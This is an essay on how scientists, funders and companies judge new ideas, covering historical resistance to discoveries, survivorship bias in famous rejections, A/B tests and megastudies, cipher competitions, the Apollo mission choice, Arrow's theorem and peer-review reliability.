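Records of accepted and rejected papers seldom show why reviewers turned down a good idea, but historians have worked out the reasons for a few famous discoveries from publications and letters. Scientists at first resisted the discoveries of continental drift, the cause of childbed fever and the main cause of stomach ulcers. In each case, some of them had good reasons for doubt.

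### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. As the historian Naomi Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift*, the edges of the continents fit together, and similar fossils and rock formations appear on opposite sides of oceans. Drift could also explain why some places once had very different climates.

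Geologists needed a new theory when Wegener proposed continental drift. Many had believed that the earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that its surface had wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. On the European version of this view, distant continents had similar fossils because the land between them had collapsed to form the ocean floor. But physicists then discovered that radioactivity heats the earth from within, and surveyors found that continents float on denser material, so they could not sink. Wegener's theory kept the ancient connections between continents without requiring any land to sink. In 1926 the American geologist Chester Longwell wrote that the hypothesis promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas" (quoted in Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*).

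Most American geologists rejected continental drift, often angrily. Oreskes disputes the usual explanation, that nobody could say what moved the continents. Scientists proposed several mechanisms in the 1920s and 1930s. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, and that these currents carry the continents along. This is close to the modern explanation. Many geologists read and cited Holmes's papers, yet American opposition continued.

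Oreskes gives three other reasons for it:

1. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses against the evidence. They thought Wegener had started with a theory and then looked for support.
2. American surveyors had predicted local variations in gravity very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. Drift implied that the crust had been squeezed thicker in places, which conflicted with this assumption.
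3. Geologists used the present to interpret the past, for example by taking certain fossils as a sign of a tropical climate. If continents and oceans had moved, such inferences became less secure.

Not everyone accepts Oreskes's account. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a rival explanation, that scientists lacked both a convincing mechanism for continental drift and the tools to test drift rigorously. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if scientists could think of a mechanism but not test it. Holmes's idea that currents deep inside the earth moved the continents was a good one, but nobody could observe those currents.

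Geologists had reason to withhold judgement on continental drift in the 1920s, partly because Wegener relied on faulty measurements. These suggested that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, whereas plates move 3 to 10 centimetres. The alternative that many Americans accepted is harder to defend. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. According to Oreskes, the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. American geologists had demanded much more evidence for drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) also argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium did not justify rejecting every form of drift.

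European scientists had the same instruments as Americans but were more receptive to continental drift. Attachment to existing theories and methods probably explains much of this difference, and lack of attention may explain some of it. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so they were not working on the questions that drift answered. The decisive evidence lay on the sea floor, and Milsom, a critic of Oreskes's history, adds that marine geologists were rare even after the Second World War.

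In the 1950s, British physicists studying magnetism in old rocks found signs that continents had moved. Others then worked out a test. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards while the earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses, the rock should contain parallel stripes magnetised in alternating directions. The US Navy had already paid for surveys that could show whether the stripes existed, and by 1966 the surveys had confirmed the prediction. According to Oreskes, geologists had by then loosened or abandoned the commitments that had counted against continental drift. A few years later, most accepted drift as part of plate tectonics.

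### Childbed fever

The physician Ignaz Semmelweis took up a post in 1846 at Vienna's maternity hospital, which had two clinics that admitted women on different days. According to figures Semmelweis later published, about 10% of mothers in the First Clinic died between 1841 and 1846, mostly from childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the Second. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* observes that the dominant medical thinking of the time could not explain the difference. Doctors often blamed bad air, for example, but both clinics were in the same hospital.

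In 1847 a student accidentally cut a colleague of Semmelweis during an autopsy. The colleague died, and his body showed damage like that in the mothers who had died. Medical students trained in the First Clinic and came to it from autopsies, while the Second Clinic trained midwives, who did not perform autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying material from corpses on their hands, and made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, about 45 of some 3,500 mothers in the First Clinic died, compared with about 350 who would have died at the earlier rate.

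Many leading obstetricians rejected Semmelweis's explanation of childbed fever. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, thought it improbable that enough infectious matter could remain around students' fingernails to kill a patient. Other critics pointed to outbreaks in places where nobody performed autopsies. Semmelweis had already widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients, but early reports by his colleagues emphasised matter from corpses. He did not publish a full account until 1861, so for years many doctors judged his idea from other people's summaries.

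Doubts about the theory were reasonable, since nobody had yet shown that microbes cause such infections and it was hard to see how an invisible trace of matter could do so much harm. But doctors could try the remedy without believing the theory. Washing hands took little effort, and a large hospital could have seen within months whether deaths fell. The mistake was to treat a gap in the explanation as a reason not to run the test.

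The mechanism Semmelweis proposed for childbed fever could not be tested properly at the time, and doctors' attachment to older theories made it seem less likely. Doctors may also have resisted it out of self-interest, because accepting it meant accepting that they had probably killed patients. Most doctors changed their minds only after Semmelweis died in 1865, as Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery spread and Louis Pasteur linked childbed fever to a particular kind of bacterium.

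### Stomach ulcers

A popular version of the ulcer story resembles the one about Semmelweis. *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) describes a medical elite that did not want to hear it was wrong. *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, by the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997), gives a more favourable account of the doctors who resisted the discovery.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and the physician Barry Marshall later helped him study them. In 1982 they examined 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The Lasker Foundation's *gut feeling* reports that 77% of the patients with stomach ulcers also had the bacteria. Marshall suggested that the bacteria might cause ulcers and submitted a report to an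 Australian gastroenterology meeting. The organisers rejected it, though they accepted 59 of the 67 submissions.

Most specialists believed that excess acid caused ulcers, and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there for long. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, which seemed to support the belief that acid was the cause. The bacteria found in ulcer patients might have been contamination, or might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Thagard therefore thinks that the hypothesis that bacteria caused ulcers did not fit what a typical gastroenterologist knew in 1983, and he is not surprised that many rejected it. Thirteen patients were also too few to overturn a theory, and a correlation could not show whether the bacteria or the ulcers came first.

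Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but it cleared up by itself. He did not get an ulcer, despite the title of Weintraub's article. The experiment left open whether the bacteria cause ulcers, especially since most infected people never get them.

Treatment provided a better test. Ulcers often came back after patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. If bacteria caused the ulcers, killing the bacteria should stop them from coming back. In a trial of 100 patients that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not. Critics objected that many patients had taken bismuth, which might heal ulcers in some other way. Austrian researchers answered this objection in 1993 with a trial that used antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers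 returned in about 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, but in very few of those who also took antibiotics.

In 1994, a panel convened by the NIH recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori, 11 years after Warren and Marshall first reported the bacteria and only six after the 1988 trial of antibiotics. Marshall had come to expect that only a new generation of specialists would accept the idea, which Thagard calls "unduly pessimistic". Practising doctors changed more slowly than researchers, partly because the new treatment could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea, while the old one made most patients feel better.

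Doctors made a clearer mistake before 1983, when they neglected evidence linking bacteria to stomach ulcers. Some researchers had once suspected bacteria, but by the middle of the twentieth century the field had dropped the idea and concentrated on acid. People had seen spiral bacteria in human stomachs without thinking them medically important. In 1975 two researchers reported a correlation between bacteria and ulcers but misidentified the species. Attachment to the acid theory made a bacterial cause seem absurd in 1983, but lack of attention probably caused more of the delay, because hardly anyone had followed up the earlier observations. Testing the idea was a small obstacle by comparison, since a trial could settle the question once someone ran it.

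### Barber's sources of resistance

The sociologist Bernard Barber drew on many such cases in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). He divided the sources of resistance into cultural and social. The cultural sources are scientists' existing theories, convictions about method and religious beliefs. The social sources include a discoverer's low professional standing, specialists' suspicion of outsiders, the influence of scientific societies and rival schools, and older scientists' resistance to younger ones.

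"Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" (Barber, 1961) describes a case in which Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper he had submitted to the British Association. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning that Rayleigh had written it.

An idea can meet resistance from several sources at once, which makes it hard to tell from a single case which source mattered most. Wegener's theory conflicted with American views on both isostasy (the floating of continents) and method, and he was a meteorologist writing about geology. A well-known geologist might have had just as much trouble getting the theory accepted. Similarly, Marshall challenged an established theory while still a trainee.

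### Nobel laureates' rejections

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects Nobel laureates' accounts of resistance from autobiographies, lectures and interviews. It identifies 19 laureates who met scepticism from other scientists about their prize-winning discoveries, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees.

Some objections were based on established theory. When Thomas Cech's group reported that RNA molecules can act like enzymes, all three referees at *Nature* criticised words such as "catalysis". A referee for a paper on superfluid helium said the system could not behave as proposed. At a biochemical journal, Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins was considered too "physical", which fits Barber's point about specialists and outsiders.

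In 1937 *Nature* rejected Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy, apparently because of limited space rather than prejudice. It already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold Krebs's letter until there was room. Krebs sent the work to another journal, which published it within two months. *Nature* later called the rejection a mistake.

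Some referees were right. Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect contained errors, and Campanario does not count that version as a Nobel-class paper. Macfarlane Burnet's manuscript on antibodies had too little experimental support, and its rejection led him to collect more data.

Reviewers may also reject an idea reasonably and later change their minds. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money to test whether scientists could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought there was almost no chance that the new DNA would find its matching sequence. By 1984 Capecchi had good evidence that it could, and the same review group responded to his new application by saying it was glad he had ignored its advice. The group had been wrong about the outcome, but its doubts may have been reasonable before he had any results.

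### Why famous rejections cannot give an error rate

Campanario warns that his sample was not systematic and that the results do not apply to all laureates. By 2009 there had been 537 laureates in medicine, chemistry and physics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Identifying Nobel Laureates* (2009), so the 24 who had trouble with journals make up less than 5%. The true share is probably higher, because many laureates may never have written about their rejections. But even the exact share would not show how often journals reject excellent work, because scientists do not win Nobel Prizes for ideas that never recovered from rejection.

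*Nobel prize winning ideas are* describes eight prize-winning papers that reviewers first rejected, and raises the question of which Nobel ideas "we are rejecting and/or delaying today". These eight papers cannot answer it, because they include only ideas that were eventually recognised.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas accepted at first | 180 | 50 |
| Good ideas rejected but later rescued | 10 | 10 |
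| Good ideas rejected and never rescued | 10 | 190 |
| Bad ideas rejected | 980 | 800 |
| Share of good ideas rejected at first | 10% | 80% |

In a hypothetical example, field A rejects 20 of its 200 good ideas (10%) and field B rejects 200 of its 250 (80%). In each field, 10 of the rejected ideas are later rescued and become famous. A historian who counted only famous rejections would find 10 in each field and see no difference. Adding the good ideas that each field accepted at first would help only slightly. The historian would then estimate that field A rejected 5% of its good ideas (10 of 190) and field B 17% (10 of 60), because the rejected ideas that nobody rescued would still be missing.

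A larger number of famous rejections can be a good sign, because it can mean that a field later accepted more of the good ideas it had rejected. If field B had later accepted 50 of its rejected ideas instead of ten, it would have five times as many famous rejections but would have lost fewer good ideas.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to learn what causes mistakes. In 1989 two chemists announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that this contradicted established theory, much as opponents of continental drift and of bacterial ulcers had done, and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. Few people cite this as an example of closed-mindedness, because the critics seem to have been right. To find out whether attachment to existing theory leads scientists to make mistakes, a researcher would have to compare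 how often it accompanied mistaken rejections and correct ones.

*Challenging dominant physics paradigms* drew on contacts with dozens of well-qualified scientists who dispute accepted theories in physics. If one of them is proved right, the rejection of that scientist's ideas will be remembered alongside the famous cases, while the other rejections will probably be forgotten.

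## Choosing between proposed designs

Lists of famous rejections leave out the good ideas that nobody took up later. A researcher can fill this gap by recording what people think of a set of designs, testing all of them regardless, and comparing the opinions with the results. Companies that run large websites come close to this, because a test may take only a few days of an engineer's time.

### Online tests

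In an A/B test, a website randomly shows some visitors its current page and others a changed version, then compares what the two groups do. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening each advertisement's headline by adding the first line of the text below it, as the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* explains.

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a suggestion at Bing that managers, who had hundreds of ideas to consider, gave a low priority. More than six months later, an engineer saw that the code would take little effort to write and launched a test. Within hours, revenue was high enough to set off an alert that usually signals a bug. The change increased revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, which was more than any earlier idea at Bing had earned. The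 six-month delay therefore cost Microsoft roughly $50 million.

The managers may never have predicted that the idea would fail. They had hundreds of suggestions to rank and probably gave each one little thought, so having too little capacity to evaluate ideas explains the mistake at least as well as prejudice does. Microsoft also made the opposite mistake, spending more than $25 million to show Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results. The feature hardly changed revenue or how much people used the site.

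At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments produce positive results. Across Microsoft, about a third of tested changes help, a third make no clear difference and a third do harm. Some of the successes are probably luck. Standard statistical tests wrongly show a benefit for about 2.5% of changes that do nothing, so if 10 of 100 changes appear to help, about two of those 10 may be flukes.

These rates measure how often people are wrong about ideas that somebody thought worth building. They don't count the good ideas that are never tested, though there should be fewer of these at Bing, which runs about 80% of proposed changes as experiments first. Success rates are also low partly because engineers who can easily test almost anything will try more ideas that are unlikely to work. Kohavi ran Microsoft's experiments, so he had an interest in promoting them and may have chosen striking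 examples, but the success rates cover far more than those examples.

A test also needs a sensible measure of success. If Bing showed worse results, people would search again and click on more advertisements. Its share of searches and its revenue would therefore rise until users left for another search engine. So Bing's managers and analysts decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

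Even a clear result may not convince people at once. In 2013 Bing tested slightly different shades for the text on its results page, and users who saw them found what they wanted more often and faster. Design experts and others were sceptical because the differences were barely visible. Few organisations could answer such doubts as easily as Microsoft, which repeated the test with 32 million users, got similar results, and estimated that the new colours would bring in more than $10 million a year.

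### Forecasts for a gym

Companies seldom record what their managers expected from each change. Researchers have recorded such expectations in megastudies, which are large field experiments that compare many treatments at once in the same population. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed four-week programmes to encourage 61,293 members of a gym chain to exercise. The paper reports 54 programmes, while Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, counts 53 and a control group.

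About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most effective one gave people a small reward for returning after a missed workout. The reward was worth an extra nine cents, according to slides on the US National Academies' website. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

Members of the public, public health academics and people who apply behavioural science professionally had all tried to predict the results. *Beware of the Expert Fallacy but Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (Timmerman Report, 2022) quotes the finding that there were "no robust correlations" between their predictions and the measured effects. The predictions were also about ten times too high. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the professionals with a model that assumed every programme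 would have no effect, and the model did at least as well. But that model cannot help anyone choose between programmes, because it makes the same prediction for all of them.

Collins accepts that the forecasts were too optimistic but thinks it is too early to conclude that people could not rank the programmes. Each forecaster judged only three programmes, so each programme received about 17 predictions from the public, nine from academics and five from practitioners. These predictions varied so much that no programme's average forecast differed significantly from any other's. One programme told people that many Americans exercised regularly, and another told them that few did. Research on social norms suggests that the first message should work better, but no forecaster saw both, so none had to compare them.

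The measured effects were also noisy. Most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, and even the best added only 0.4 visits a week. By a rough calculation from Collins's figures, two equally good programmes would differ by at least 0.1 visits a week by chance about three times in ten. Even a forecaster who knew every programme's true effect would therefore have ranked some of them differently from the measured results. The gym study is strong evidence that people overestimated the programmes' effects, but weak evidence that they could not tell the better programmes from the worse.

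### Later megastudies

Larger experiments with fewer options give forecasters a fairer chance. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 text reminders about flu shots on Walmart customers. This time forecasters predicted the results for every message. According to Collins, the public's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured vaccination rates, while the scientists' predictions had none. The public also estimated the average effect about right, while the scientists put it about 25% too low. The scientists were mostly from leading business schools, but there were only 24 of them, so their average forecasts may have been noisier.

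Neither group predicted the winning message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you" and repeated the reminder three days later. But forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are still useful. In the earlier model of scoring, the message they rated highest out of 22 would, on average, be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.9 for the true best.

Forecasters in megastudies also face a harder task than someone choosing from all the proposals. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) explains that scientists submitted more than 30 sets of messages for the flu study. The organisers kept nine after considering feasibility, overlap and likely impact, and all 22 messages in those nine worked better than sending nothing. If the organisers had already removed most of the weak ideas, the rest would be hard to rank, like NIH applications that have already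 won funding. Nobody tested the rejected sets, so we don't know whether they included a better message.

In a later study, forecasters made a more expensive mistake. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested different messages about Covid boosters on patients of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. One message also offered a free return trip with Lyft, a taxi service. Members of the public and behavioural scientists both expected that message to work best, but adding the free trip did not increase vaccination.

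| Patients who got a booster within 30 days | Reminder only | Reminder and free ride |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by the public | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Forecast by behavioural scientists | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| Measured result | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Among patients who received no message, 5.1% got a booster, so reminders helped but the free ride added nothing. The White House had worked with Uber and Lyft on a similar offer in 2021, which nobody had evaluated. But the CVS patients had all completed their first course of vaccination, and free rides might do more for people who have never managed to reach a clinic.

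Across the eight messages, the correlation between forecasts and results was −0.01 for the public and 0.24 for the scientists. These figures are weak evidence about general skill, because a correlation from eight points is very uncertain and the messages hardly differed in effect. After adjustment for the optimizer's curse, the worst reminder still had about 80% of the effect of the best. Choosing the wrong reminder would have done little harm, but paying for rides would have wasted a lot of money.

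Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022) tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between supporters of the two main American parties, chosen from 252 submissions. The public, academics and practitioners each expected about half of the 25 to work, but 23 did. A panel relying on those forecasts might have abandoned the project.

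In a study of messages encouraging people to wear masks, forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, but every group overestimated the effects. *Politicizing mask-wearing* points out that researchers who expect a large effect may recruit too few people to detect a small one, and so reject a treatment that works. Language models may now help with forecasting. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave them the plans of economics experiments and found that their forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming either no effect or the average effect in other papers.

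These studies suggest that people have some ability to rank designs, but that this ability varies and they seldom identify the best one. Testing every design works better where it is possible. But a megastudy may need hundreds of thousands of participants, and as Collins argues, the best message for one gym chain may not be the best elsewhere.

### Ciphers that rivals try to break

Some designs are unsafe to test by using them. If a new encryption method is weak, criminals may have read years of private messages before anyone notices. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and invite other experts to break them before anyone relies on them.

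The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known competitions. In 2016 it asked for methods that would resist attack by quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption that protects the internet. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Researchers around the world then tried to break them, and NIST narrowed the field in several rounds, considering speed and size as well as security.

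Two of the surviving designs were broken surprisingly late. Rainbow, a method of signing documents digitally, dated from 2005 and became a NIST finalist in 2020. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, relied on an idea from 2011. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that specialists had not connected with the problem.

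Anyone could run either attack and see whether it recovered the key. NIST had not yet made either method a standard, so the competition prevented two false positives. But Rainbow came close to becoming a standard, after experts had looked for weaknesses in it for well over a decade. If a surviving method has a similar weakness that nobody has found, all the reviewers have made the same mistake.

NIST reduces this risk by choosing methods that rely on different mathematics. In August 2024 it published its first three standards, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. In March 2025 it chose HQC as a second method for agreeing on keys, in case someone breaks the first, and planned to finish that standard in 2027. It also opened a contest for more signature methods, which had 14 candidates left by October 2024.

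Competitions of this kind protect much less well against false negatives. Testing can prove a method insecure but not secure, so judges may drop a good method because too few people have studied it. They may also drop one because it is slow. Researchers then have little reason to keep attacking the rejected method, so it never builds up the record of surviving attacks that would show it deserved to win.

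After an attack broke SIKE in 2022, someone could easily have written off the whole family of related schemes, which would have been another false negative. SQIsign, one of the 14 signature candidates, uses related mathematics but does not reveal the extra information that the attack needed. Researchers also used the mathematics behind the attack to make SQIsign faster.

NIST's caution still makes sense for encryption. A weak standard could expose the data of billions of people, while rejecting the best of several secure methods may only make some connections slower.

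### Three routes to the moon

NASA could neither run an A/B test nor invite the public to attack its designs when it had to decide how to reach the moon. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a landing by the end of the decade, and engineers had three main plans for it:

- **Direct ascent.** One enormous rocket would launch a spacecraft that landed on the moon and flew home in one piece.
- **Earth-orbit rendezvous.** Smaller rockets would launch parts or fuel separately, and the crew's spacecraft would be made ready in orbit around the earth.
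- **Lunar-orbit rendezvous.** The main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the moon while a small lander took astronauts down and back.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (1995), James Hansen's history for NASA, describes how badly many colleagues received the plan. Lunar-orbit rendezvous made the whole mission much lighter by leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in lunar orbit. Anything taken down to the moon's surface and back needs fuel to land and more fuel to leave, and a rocket has to lift all of that fuel from the earth.

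Sceptics of lunar-orbit rendezvous had good reasons. Nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together in orbit, and astronauts who failed to do it near the moon would die there, whereas a crew in earth orbit could come home. Max Faget, who led the design of NASA's crewed spacecraft, accused Houbolt of presenting misleading figures. Some of the early estimates did assume a lander far lighter than the one that flew.

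In November 1961 Houbolt went over his superiors' heads and wrote to Robert Seamans, one of NASA's most senior officials. NASA then compared the plans in more detail. Engineers in Houston, including Faget's colleagues, had been struggling to design a single craft that could both land on the moon and carry a crew back through the earth's atmosphere, and many of them came to favour a separate lander. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre had preferred earth-orbit rendezvous, endorsed Houbolt's plan in June 1962 as the most likely to meet Kennedy's deadline. NASA announced the next month that it had chosen the plan, although Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, continued to object.

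The practical difficulty of designing the alternatives also pushed engineers towards the plan Houbolt argued for in his letter, so the choice was not simply a case of one person defeating a bureaucracy. Engineers could not test a whole mission in 1962, but they could calculate weights, and those calculations narrowed the dispute. Docking in orbit remained risky until astronauts practised it in the mid-1960s.

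The 1969 landing proved that lunar-orbit rendezvous worked, but not that it was the best of the three plans, because nobody flew the other two. NASA's engineers also wanted several things at once, including safety, low weight and an early landing, and a plan could be better than the others on one and worse on another.

### When no design is best on every criterion

Suppose a village is choosing between three water pumps, and everyone agrees how they rank on price, reliability and ease of repair.

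| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Reliability | B | C | A |
| Ease of repair | C | A | B |

Suppose villagers are choosing between three pumps. Pump A beats B on price and ease of repair, B beats C on price and reliability, and C beats A on reliability and ease of repair. If the villagers always prefer the pump that wins on more criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever pump they choose, they prefer another one. The order of discussion can then decide the outcome, even though nobody has misjudged any of the pumps. If they compare A with B and then the winner with C, they end up with C, but if they start with B and C, they end up with A.

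If the three rankings were random and independent, such a cycle would appear about one time in 18, though cycles become more common as the number of designs grows.

Awarding points for each position avoids cycles but causes a different problem. Suppose there are four pumps, and the villagers give three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. The order is A, B, C, D on both price and reliability, and B, C, D, A on ease of repair. B wins with seven points to A's six. C and D are worse than B on every criterion, so nobody would buy them. But if the villagers remove both and give one point for first place, A beats B by two points to one. A seller could therefore change the result by entering two pumps like C and D.

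In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can meet four requirements at once. The method must produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings, place A above B whenever every voter does, compare A with B using only the voters' rankings of those two, and not let one voter decide everything.

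#### The dispute among engineers

George Hazelrigg brought the theorem into engineering in a 1996 paper. Engineers often survey customers and combine their preferences into scores for competing designs. Hazelrigg argued that a group of customers may have no consistent set of preferences to satisfy, so these methods can lead engineers to a poor design. He recommended judging designs by a single measure, such as the company's expected profit.

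Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in 1999 that choosing between designs is different from holding an election. Arrow's theorem assumes the only information is how each voter ranks the options. But engineers can usually also measure how much cheaper or more reliable one pump is than another, and someone can decide how much extra reliability is worth paying for.

For example, suppose A costs €300 less than B but lasts two years less. If the village values an extra year of use at €200, B is the better choice, because its two extra years are worth €400. If it values a year at €100, A is better. Either way, the village can compare all the pumps in money and avoid a cycle.

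Maarten Franssen defended the theorem's relevance in 2005. He argued that measuring how long a pump lasts does not measure how much someone values the extra years. Engineers can measure weights and prices on a physical scale, but they cannot assume that preferences about different criteria share a common scale.

The theorem is therefore much less of an obstacle when one person, or a group that agrees, can say what trade-offs they would accept. A pump that is worse than another on every criterion is still the wrong one to buy, so the theorem does not show that every choice between designs is arbitrary. But the villagers cannot learn from better tests how many euros a year of use is worth. If they disagree about that, they have to combine their own preferences, as the voters do in Arrow's original problem.

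## Trials of better selection procedures

Most panels can't test every proposal the way companies test web pages, so they depend on people's judgement. Funders and conferences have tried several ways to make better use of that judgement.

| Procedure | Main problem it addresses | What researchers have mostly measured |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers per proposal | Noise | Reliability |
| Panel discussion | Facts that only one member knows | Reliability |
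| Drawing lots between similar proposals | Bias and wasted effort near the funding line | Cost and who applies |
| Letting one reviewer champion a proposal | Novelty penalty | Validity, using old scores |
| Betting on which findings will replicate | Noise and scattered knowledge | Validity |
| AI comments on reviews | Reviewers' lack of time | Quality of the reviews |

No trial seems to have shown that any of these procedures helps a funder choose better projects, partly because most trials ended long before the projects did. The best evidence on quality comes from rejected conference papers, where the reviewers' average score predicted later success better than a single enthusiastic review did.

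### More reviewers

An NIH application usually gets about three reviewers. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used data from the experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. About 26 scientists read each proposal, so the researchers could separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

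These figures fit a standard formula. If two reviewers' scores correlate at c, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). Forscher and colleagues' estimates imply that c is about 0.08. Other researchers have found more agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several estimates of about 0.2, the value also used in the earlier model of scoring.

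| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability if c = 0.08 | Reliability if c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In that model, with c at 0.08, going from 3 to 12 reviewers would raise the expected quality of the top-scoring proposal out of 100 from 1.12 to 1.77 standard deviations above average. This is an upper limit, because the model assumes that reviewers share no errors.

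*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that estimates of agreement can be low because the range of proposals is restricted to fairly good ones. It found agreement above 0.6 across the full range of applications to two American funders. The objection also applies to Forscher and colleagues, because the NIH eventually funded all of the 48 proposals they studied, half of them after revision. But the low figures are the relevant ones for choosing between good applications, which is where panels struggle, since they rarely have trouble rejecting the weakest. Mistakes also matter less when the proposals hardly differ.

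Reviews can also become more reliable without getting better at identifying good ideas. Reviewers in the experiment agreed most about the applicant's record and least about how significant or innovative the project was. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers simply counted publications and past grants. A funder could increase agreement by giving these counts more weight, but this would disadvantage newcomers with good ideas.

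The main objection to adding reviewers is the extra work. Twelve reviews of each of 100 proposals make 1,200 reviews instead of 300, and many funders already struggle to find reviewers. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany is testing one answer, distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals (Research on Research Institute, *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*). The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications, but reviewers are judging their competitors. The method also doesn't remove luck from selection. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* compared it with another way of selecting proposals and concluded that selection is "fundamentally unstable".

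### Panel discussion

Discussion should help most when one member knows something the others don't. A biologist who remembers that a method failed in another laboratory can save a panel from a mistake that averaging would not correct. Reviewers mostly like discussion. Those surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) thought it clarified differences of opinion and informed members who had not been assigned the application, although some complained that those members said little.

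In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed the recreated NIH panels described earlier. Three members of a panel scored each application before the meeting and again after discussing it. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more with one another, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale. With so few applications, chance could just about explain this increase.

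One application, "Molloy", started with an average score of 3 in two panels (lower scores are better). In one panel, all three reviewers had announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that members had raised "pretty serious concerns" for such a good score. All three then changed their scores to 5. The other panel left the score at 3, and a third panel had ranked the application too low to discuss.

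The researchers counted 71 exchanges in which members explained or challenged a score, and suggest that each panel was forming its own idea of what the numbers meant. NIH procedure also encourages agreement, because members who did not review an application are expected to score it within the range set by the three who did, and must announce when they don't.

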